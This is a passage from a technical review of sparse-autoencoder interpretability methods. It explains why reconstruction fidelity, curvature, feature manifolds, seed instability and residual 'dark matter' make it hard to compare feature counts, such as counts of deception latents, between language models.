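Zaher and colleagues explain the effect of curvature by counting directions. A set of $k$ active latents can describe only a flat region of at most $k$ dimensions. A curved surface with $d$ dimensions needs $d$ directions to move along it and up to $d(d+1)/2$ more to describe how it bends. A seven-dimensional surface therefore needs up to 35 directions, just over the 32 latents available in the experiment. At the Gemma layers where they estimated a floor, $d$ was between about 15 and 26, which gives a maximum of 135 to 377 directions, far more than 50 active latents can cover.

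They argue that the error from curvature would remain even with an unlimited dictionary. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' point that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction. The "wall" is better understood as an obstacle at practical widths. Zaher and colleagues limit their conclusion to the widths that researchers can train, and leave open what happens beyond them.

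The results also depend on the Gemma Scope SAEs, whose training budgets varied with width. The widest SAEs were furthest from convergence, which could make extra width look less useful than it is. The error measure also differs from FVU, because it divides each token's squared error by the squared length of that token's activation vector, then drops the highest and lowest 5 per cent of the results.

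Most importantly, the study compares layers within each model, so the claim that curvature makes one model harder to reconstruct than another is an inference from its results. Zaher and colleagues provide some support for this inference. They fitted the relationship on one Gemma model and used it to predict the exponents in the other, and the $R^2$ was above 0.92 in both directions. But the two models belong to one family and their SAEs come from one developer, so the same relationship may not hold between, say, Llama and Qwen.

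In Gemma 2 9B, error peaks around the middle of the network, dips, and then rises sharply in the final layers. The peak may come earlier or later in another model, which is another reason to compare models at several depths.

### One feature can take up many latents

Curvature can also make a feature count misleading. Some features vary continuously or have several dimensions. For instance, Engels and colleagues found circular features for weekdays and months in language models. Such a feature manifold is one concept, but an SAE can represent it with any number of latents.

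A circle is simple enough to calculate. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and the SAE has $N$ evenly spaced latents, only one of which may be active at a time. If that latent fires at the best possible strength, the fraction of variance left unexplained is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{N}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

When only one latent can be active at a time, the error in reconstructing the circle is 18 per cent with 4 latents, 5 per cent with 8 and 0.6 per cent with 24. This one concept therefore takes more latents as the required fidelity rises. If two latents could be active together, 4 would be enough to reproduce the whole circle exactly.

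Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied what happens when such features compete with others for latents. They treat training as the allocation of a limited budget. If feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. The best use of one more latent is wherever it reduces this sum most. Suppose a common manifold occurs on 10 per cent of tokens and another latent would reduce its loss by 0.01. That lowers the total by 0.001. A first latent for a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 can lower it by at most about 0.0001, even if it removes the feature's whole loss of 1. The SAE therefore does better to refine the common feature, although a rare one about bioweapons might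 matter far more to an auditor.

How serious this becomes depends on two exponents. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If it is smaller, the number discovered grows only as

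$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an SAE with 100 times as many latents would discover only about 40 times as many features.

A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Most of the other latents went to the manifold.

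Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way, because neither exponent is known for real language models. But when they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in strength like this, they may not absorb many latents. Their model also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, which is not true of real SAEs.

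### Two readings of a higher count

Suppose the SAEs for Model A and Model B have the same fidelity and L0, and researchers find 40 deception latents in A's SAE and 120 in B's. Model B may have more deception features, or the two models may represent the same features but B's activations may need more latents to reach that fidelity. For example, if B's deception features are more curved, each could take three latents where A's take one.

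Difficulty in reconstructing activations can also change the count indirectly. If B's activations contain more noise, B needs a wider dictionary to reach the same score, and a wider dictionary may split deception features unrelated to the noise. The extra latents may instead fit the noise and never receive a label, so the count would barely change. Researchers can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that B needed a wider SAE.

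How hard a model's activations are to reconstruct is not a reliable sign of how much the model has learned. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), SAEs explained about the same share of variance in a trained Pythia-70M as in an untrained copy. They explained much more of the variance in two components of the attention mechanism, the query vectors and especially the key vectors. The paper suggests that these vectors are easier to reconstruct because they carry much less information.

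Researchers can partly test the second reading by examining the extra latents. Michaud and colleagues expect latents that share a low-dimensional manifold to point in very similar directions once there are many of them. Counting groups of latents that have similar directions and fire on similar text, instead of counting individual latents, would reduce the effect of splitting. But the result depends on the similarity cutoff. With only four latents on a circle, neighbouring directions are 90 degrees apart, so no reasonable cutoff would group them.

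As a control, researchers could also count latents for ordinary subjects, such as cooking, sport and geography, in the same two SAEs. If B has three times as many for nearly every subject, its higher deception count probably reflects how finely its SAE divides concepts. If B has more only for deception, a real difference between the models is more likely.

Even this control could hide a real difference. A more capable model may know more about both cooking and deception, and dividing the deception count by the control count would remove any such general increase in knowledge along with the effect of splitting. Karvonen and colleagues found that the *SAEBench* tests that use known concepts gave quite different patterns for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, although the reconstruction patterns were similar. They attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions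 and demographics.

### Adjusting fidelity for difficulty

Instead of adjusting the count, researchers could adjust the fidelity target, asking each SAE to do equally well relative to what is achievable on its model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, published in September, introduced a score of this kind, called reference-normalised FVE:

$$\mathrm{RFVE} = \frac{\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{ref}}}$$

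The reference is another predictor with the same inputs and the same target. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs that encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens in Qwen3.5-9B, and some of these SAEs predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage that is not in their input. No method can do this perfectly, so a low FVE might be due to the task. The reference for the SAEs with this task is therefore a dense predictor of width 1,024, which has no sparsity limit.

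For ordinary reconstruction, RFVE equals FVE because the reference is the identity function, which copies its input and has an FVE of 1. Wang and colleagues reported 93.8 per cent for an SAE that reconstructs its own passage, so that figure is not adjusted for how difficult Qwen's activations are to reconstruct.

To compare difficulty across models, the reference would need a limit of its own. An obvious choice is a dense predictor that has to pass each activation through $m$ numbers. If the predictor is linear, the best one is a reconstruction from the first $m$ principal components. The two models from the start of this section show how much then depends on $m$. Suppose the SAE for each model has an FVE of 80 per cent:

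| Components in the reference, $m$ | Reference FVE, Model A | Reference FVE, Model B | Adjusted score, A | Adjusted score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90.7% | 32.7% | 0.88 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 69.3% | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| 473 | 99.9% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Model B's SAE looks almost three times as good as A's with the smallest reference, but only 11 per cent better with the largest. A ratio above 1 also has no clear meaning as a share of what is achievable.

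Setting $m$ equal to L0 is the least arbitrary choice because both methods then use the same number of values per token. Researchers can also compare the error each method leaves. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE removed 46 per cent of the content error that 64 principal components left. This fraction cannot exceed 1, and removing PC1 beforehand prevents one direction from dominating it.

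The principal-component reference is still an imperfect measure of how difficult activations are for an SAE to reconstruct. In the model with 1,000 sparse, perpendicular features, ten principal components explain just 1 per cent of the variance, so the activations would count as extremely difficult, although an SAE can reconstruct them exactly. The SAE also has an advantage that the count of active numbers leaves out, because which latents are active carries information too. An SAE with frozen random directions would be a closer reference in that respect.

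A geometric adjustment would use curvature and intrinsic dimension to predict a typical SAE's error at a given width and L0, then match SAEs on how far their error is above or below that prediction. Zaher and colleagues' results make this conceivable, but data from only two models provide little basis for predicting the error in a third. Matching on the distance to each model's fidelity floor has a similar problem, because estimating the floor requires SAEs of several widths and the estimate depends on the formula used.

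Any of these adjustments also changes what the comparison holds equal. If the best practical SAE explains 90 per cent of the variance in an easy model and 70 per cent in a hard one, SAEs that reach nine-tenths of those levels explain 81 and 63 per cent. Both do equally well relative to the best practical SAE for their model, but the hard model's SAE leaves 37 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 19 per cent for the easy model's. A deception feature in the unexplained variance would not be counted.

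## What a good fidelity score says about the features found

Suppose Model A has 100 deception features and its SAE finds 60 per cent of them, while Model B has 150 and its SAE finds 40 per cent. If neither SAE splits features, both counts are 60, even though Model B has 50 per cent more deception features.

Recall is the share of a model's features that its SAE finds. Feature counts are comparable only if recall is about the same in both models, so matching fidelity helps only if it also makes recall roughly equal. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers can't check this directly on one, but they can on artificial activations built from features they chose.

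### Equal scores with unequal recall

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active in each sample. To imitate the long tail found in practice, they varied how often each feature was active, from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data.

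They tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. They counted a true feature as recovered if at least one latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

The four SAEs used the same data, width and target L0, and all explained about 71 per cent of the variance. However, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent.

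The recovered features were almost all common, which explains why the score was so uninformative. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features produce about 55 per cent of all firings, and the most common 43 per cent produce nearly 99 per cent, so an SAE could miss all the others with little change in its FVE. If TopK had recovered features strictly in order of frequency, it would have missed every feature that fires in fewer than about one sample in 1,100. Templeton and colleagues also found that rare features were often missing from their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

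In an easier version of the test, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. So an SAE can find the right dictionary under favourable conditions. In the same test, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

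TopK's recall fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent when only the feature frequencies changed. Two language models could differ in the same way, with one using its features evenly and the other having a long tail of rarely used ones. At those recall rates, 60 deception features in the first model and 140 in the second would both give a count of about 60.

These artificial features fired independently of one another, unlike real ones, and the space was very crowded. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, not 100. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. Three of the SAEs they trained on it had nearly the same explained variance:

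| SAE | L0 setting | Explained variance | Average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |

The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Within each of the four designs, the SAE with the higher explained variance also had the higher similarity, so fidelity gives some information about recovery when the design stays the same. But those SAEs also had higher L0, which may explain their higher similarity.

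### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues could not measure recall. Instead, they tested whether the usual scores would expose an SAE that had little chance to learn features. They trained three handicapped versions on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
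- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, which largely determines in advance what activates each latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
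|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can identify a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the most relevant latents. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change the model's answer about one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others, such as the language people speak there.

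Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the handicapped SAEs match fully trained ones is too generous, because it takes the best handicapped version for each test. The soft-frozen SAE came close on explained variance, causal editing and automated interpretability (0.88 against 0.90), but it was 13 points behind on probing when the classifier used five latents. The frozen decoder did well on probing and badly on explained variance. A fidelity target of 0.78 would have excluded both fully frozen versions.

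A fidelity check would have accepted the soft-frozen autoencoder, which is more worrying. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is effectively no chance that any of its latents could align with a given feature. But its directions were less random than this suggests, because each latent only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. That allows a turn of 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, or 18 degrees, explained variance fell to 0.691, while accuracy with one latent fell only from 0.659 to 0.637.

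The handicapped versions of TopK were also competitive on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK recovered artificial features well because the data was simplified. That may be true, but this test can't show it. The test shows that the scores don't clearly separate a trained TopK SAE from a partly random one, but it doesn't measure how many features the trained one recovered.

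### Language models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

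In many settings, reconstruction and interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models, and well above those for the control. The interpretability gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

One explanation Heap and colleagues consider for the similar scores is that text is already sparse, because most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of this sparsity. The latents support this explanation, since those in random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

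Even if the SAEs described the random models correctly, a feature count could still be wrong, because a latent that fires only on the word "deceive" might be labelled "deception" in a trained or a random model. Researchers could estimate how many labels come from vocabulary alone by repeating the count on a randomised copy of each model.

### Different features with the same error

A small example shows why reconstruction can't identify individual features. Suppose a model represents deception along the direction $(1, 0)$ and money along $(0, 1)$, and the activation for some token is $(2, 4)$. An SAE with exactly these two latents gives them strengths of 2 and 4. Now rotate both directions by 37 degrees, to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The rotated SAE gives its latents strengths of 4 and 2:

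$$4 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) + 2 \times (-0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ 4)$$

Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active latents whose strengths add up to 6, so the sparsity penalty is also the same. But neither latent in the rotated SAE stands for deception alone. A researcher might count one deception latent in the original SAE and none, or two, in the rotated one.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give the general argument for a linear autoencoder with no sparsity limit. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular unit directions, the reconstruction of $x$ is $WW^\top x$. Rotating the directions by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ gives $W' = WQ$, and

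$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

so every reconstruction stays the same while the strengths of the individual latents change.

Sparsity can distinguish the two SAEs. When deception occurs without money, as in the activation $(5, 0)$, the original SAE needs only one latent. The rotated encoder would compute 4 and −3, and ReLU would set the −3 to zero, leaving a squared error of 9. Training therefore favours the original directions if the two features often occur separately. If deception nearly always occurs with money in the training text, few tokens separate the two SAEs.

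Gupte and colleagues saw a similar gap in Pythia-160M between how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how informative its individual latents are. They trained the model repeatedly on its own output and fine-tuned an existing SAE to adapt to the changes. Fine-tuning largely restored reconstruction, and classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but classifiers that used only the top few did not. The information was still present but had spread over more latents. In Gemma-2-2B, the results varied by layer and by measure.

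There is evidence that the directions an SAE learns are not arbitrary. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* describes experiments that removed different combinations of a prompt's 16 strongest latents and tried to predict the effect on the model's output by adding up the effects of removing each latent alone. For all 18 pairs of model and task, the predictions were more accurate with the learned latents than with random rotations of them. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the sums left a median of 2.2 per cent of the variation unexplained with the learned latents and 12.0 per cent with the rotated ones. However, a second SAE with different latents might pass the same test.

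Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer weaker reassurance. They kept the strengths of the active latents but used one fixed random shuffle to reassign them to other latents. The reconstructions then damaged predictions much more in GPT-2, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, so it matters which latent has which strength. But as they acknowledge, a dictionary that nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to the shuffle. Shuffling would presumably also make predictions worse for an SAE with frozen random directions, since its encoder also learns when to use each direction.

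### Different features from the same data

If fidelity determined the features, two training runs with the same settings and data would find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both methods matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

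Only 30 per cent of the 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B were shared across runs, compared with 42 per cent of the 32,768 on Pythia-160M. The latents that fired most often were the most likely to recur in every run. Some that did not recur were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The overlap between two runs does not measure recall, because some latents recur in almost every run and others hardly ever do. If each run instead found a random 42 per cent of a fixed set of features, any feature found in one run would have a 42 per cent chance of turning up in another. After eight more runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1 per cent, of the original latents would still be unmatched. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35 per cent of one SAE's latents were unmatched in all the others. Pooling a few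 runs therefore won't produce a complete list of features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, saw the same split in 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Massive activations are one cause of such instability, but there are others, including the choice of design and L0:

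| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | L0 | Explained variance | Latents that almost always reappear | Latents that almost never do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The bottom two SAEs have equal fidelity, but the TopK one has three times as many latents that almost never reappear. In the two TopK rows, raising L0 improved reconstruction but made the latents less reproducible.

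Width has a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries, while *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that SAEs with just 15 latents matched 93.3 per cent of them between runs. If Model B needs a wider SAE than Model A to reach the agreed fidelity, B's count will probably also vary more between seeds.

Training for longer helps, but the fidelity score gives little indication of how long is enough. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but the similarity between latents from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000.

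*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* shows a similar delay in Gemma-2-2B. After 5 million training tokens, a BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction was close to that of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, but only 2 per cent of its latents closely matched the reference. After 50 million, 29 per cent did. Even very long training may not stabilise every latent, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8 per cent remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

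### How much the instability matters

Gerasimov and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss SAEs because of this. Removing unstable latents changed reconstruction and prediction loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words in 39 per cent of cases for unstable latents, against 11 per cent for stable ones. Few latents recurred between SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2, so stability distinguished trained models from random ones, which interpretability scores did not.

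The individual unstable latents differed across runs, but together they covered much the same subspace, or set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane containing those 20.

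This helps researchers who want to know which regions of activation space a model uses. It helps less with counting, because knowing the plane doesn't tell them whether it contains two features or twenty. Counting only the stable latents would give a more reproducible number, but unstable latents fire less often on average, so the filter would tend to remove rare features, including safety-relevant ones.

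Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's representations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of features, and prove that a dictionary with the right sparsity, if fitted well enough, recovers the most common features first. Wider dictionaries then keep these features and add rarer ones. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the latents at a width of roughly 4,000 had a match at every larger width up to 131,072.

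If this theory holds for the models that safety researchers study, SAE features are more real than the seed results suggest. But a count would still depend on how often each feature occurs. Two SAEs that each recover their model's 50,000 most common features have equal recall only if the models have the same number of features. A deception feature ranked 60,000th would be missing from the count, even if the model used it whenever it deceived someone.

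### How far apart two counts must be

If researchers can bound recall, they can work out how large a difference between counts must be to show that one model has more features. Ignoring splitting and labelling errors, a model with a count of $C$ and a recall of $r$ has $C/r$ features. Suppose recall is between 40 and 60 per cent in each model, and the counts of deception features are 60 for A and 80 for B. Then A has between 100 and 150 deception features and B has between 133 and 200, so A could still have more. B's count would have to be over 1.5 times A's to rule that out. If recall could be anywhere from 7 to 43 per cent, as in the artificial data, B's count would have to be more than six times A's.

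Researchers can estimate recall by listing concepts in advance, confirming with a separate classifier that the model represents each one, and counting how many have their own latent. If 25 of 50 concepts do, estimated recall is 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 36 to 64 per cent. That uncertainty alone means one model's feature count would have to be about 1.8 times the other's to show that it has more features. The estimate is also probably too high for rare features, because researchers will mostly list concepts they already know, and SAEs find common concepts more easily.

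*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. But agreement between seeds doesn't show what fraction of the model's features the autoencoders found. If every run misses the same rare features, the counts will agree closely and all be too low.

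## What the unexplained residual contains

The unexplained residual may contain features that a wider dictionary would have found, which a feature count ought to include. It may also contain error that the SAE itself produced, which corresponds to nothing in the model. FVU measures only the total, so it doesn't show how much of either there is.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Interpretability researchers often call the residual "dark matter", but an early use of the phrase was narrower. In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah used it for features too rare for an SAE to find. Anthropic's largest SAE had found about 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses,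 streets and parks, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as Anthropic had found. These rare features might be the vast majority of a model's features, though less important because they seldom come up.

Templeton and colleagues looked for concepts that had no latents in the SAEs they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about that concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 per cent of them.

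Templeton and colleagues then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes roughly a billion live latents, and the largest SAE had about 12 million. Both the model and the SAEs are now old, but the artificial-data tests described earlier show the same bias towards common features.

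A concept without its own latent isn't necessarily in the residual. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. A feature count would then omit New York City even though the reconstruction contained the information.

Very rare features also add little to the residual's size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Suppose an SAE missed 100 million features, each occurring on one token in a billion, with a squared length equal to 1 per cent of the total variance when present. Each token would contain an average of 0.1 of these features, so all 100 million together would account for only 0.1 per cent of the variance, and nearly all of a 35 per cent residual would have to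 come from something else.

### Candidates for the rest

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use the phrase for all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. They start from a simple model in which an activation is a sum of $M$ sparse features plus a dense remainder $D(x)$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,y_i + D(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength on this token, which is usually zero. Suppose an SAE with $n$ latents learns the $n$ most common features, but gets their directions and strengths slightly wrong, as $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$. The unexplained residual is then

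$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i=n+1}^{M} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i\,y_i-\hat{w}_i\,\hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

A wider dictionary should reduce the number of absent features. The dense part is anything that a few active directions can't capture, which might be random noise or something the model uses. The introduced error comes from the SAE. For example, a penalty on the strengths of active latents makes the SAE reconstruct even correctly identified features too weakly.

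Curved features are hard to classify under this scheme. When several latents approximate a curve, the parts they miss could count as introduced error, because the SAE already represents the feature, though roughly, or as absent features, because more latents would capture them.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to separate absent features from the SAE's own mistakes by testing how much of the error a linear formula could predict from the original activation. Suppose a model represents money and deception along perpendicular directions. Its SAE has no money latent, and its deception latent doesn't fire below a strength of 1. The error then contains the activation's entire money component, which a linear formula predicts perfectly. The SAE's error on deception is nonlinear, because deception strengths of 0, 0.5 and 3 leave errors of 0, 0.5 and 0, and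 no straight line passes through all three points.

The researchers used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because those are easier to reconstruct. The procedure was as follows:

1. Compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ for every activation.
2. On 150,000 activations, find the matrix $B$ and offset $c$ that make $Bx + c$ as close as possible to $e$.
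3. Call $Bx + c$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - (Bx + c)$, the nonlinear error.
4. Measure how well the prediction works on the other 97,000 activations.

The prediction of the error vector had an $R^2$ of 15 to 72 per cent, depending on the SAE, with lower values for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. A separate linear formula predicted the error's squared length much better, with an $R^2$ of 70 to 95 per cent, so the activation is a good indicator of how badly the SAE will do on a token. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

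The formula did more than correct for reconstructions that were too short, although those in Gemma Scope were about 10 per cent shorter than the original activations. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation, whereas correcting only for length would have given a value close to 1.

Engels and colleagues summarise the vector result by saying that about half of the error is linearly predictable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that their $R^2$ is an average over the coordinates of the vector. A coordinate with very little error counts as much as one with a lot, so the average may differ from the predictable share of the total error.

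### The part that more latents don't remove

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both near the middle of the network, increasing the SAE width at a fixed L0 shrank the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. At other layers, the nonlinear error also seemed to fall a little, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error.

Rough figures for layer 20 of the 9B model show what this does to the make-up of the residual. For SAEs with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

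$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where 0.186 is the fidelity floor. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were approximately equal, so each was about half of the total of 0.311. Assuming that the nonlinear part stays at that level, the curve gives these values:

| Part of the FVU | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
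| Linear, shrinking with width | 0.125 | 0.033 | Absent features |
| Linear, left at any width | 0.031 | 0.031 | Dense part |
| Nonlinear | 0.155 | 0.155 | Mostly introduced error |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 | |

Making the dictionary 64 times as wide removes about three quarters of the part of the residual that can shrink, but less than a third of the total residual. The nonlinear share of the residual rises from 50 to 71 per cent.

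The explanations in the right-hand column are hypotheses. Engels and colleagues reason that absent features must be in the linear part because only that part falls as the SAE learns more. But Leask and colleagues showed that a wider SAE also describes old features more finely, so some of the reduction may come from features the narrower SAE already had. The floor and the constant nonlinear error are also extrapolations beyond the widths anyone has trained.

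### Testing whether the two parts differ

If the linear part contains more unlearned features, a second SAE should reconstruct it better than the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on each part of the error from the SAE with about 16,000 latents. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the one trained on the nonlinear error. Its latents also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by whether a language model could predict when each latent would fire from a description of it.

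The differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE could still explain 41 per cent of the variance in the nonlinear error, so the error has plenty of structure. That structure may not come from features of the model, because the original SAE's mistakes can also follow a pattern, such as depending on which latents are active.

Another test measured how well a linear formula predicts the squared length of each part. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, such a formula can be exact. For example, if two features have strengths 2 and 3, the squared length is 4, 9 or 13 when at least one is present. This always equals twice the component along the first feature's direction plus three times the component along the second's. Across 329 SAEs, a linear formula predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly.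 Its predictions were notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which again suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

Both parts matter to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, prediction loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size, though adding the linear part perhaps led to slightly more recovery than its size would predict. This doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains features, since correcting an SAE mistake would also improve predictions.

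Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed, but replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose the latents and their strengths for each activation. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the SAE causes the nonlinear error, the cause must therefore be mostly the dictionary's directions or the limit on active latents, rather than the encoder's choice of latents and strengths.

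### When absent features look nonlinear

Linear prediction works best when absent features point away from the ones that the SAE has learned, but in a crowded space they may not. Suppose an SAE has latents for the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, can use only one at a time, and lacks a third feature with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. It reconstructs the two learned features perfectly whenever either occurs alone. When the third occurs alone, the best reconstruction is $(0, 0.8)$, which leaves an error of $(0.6, 0)$. A linear formula that correctly predicts no error for the two learned features must predict no error for every activation, so it misses the error on the third. The method would class that whole error as nonlinear, although an absent feature caused it.

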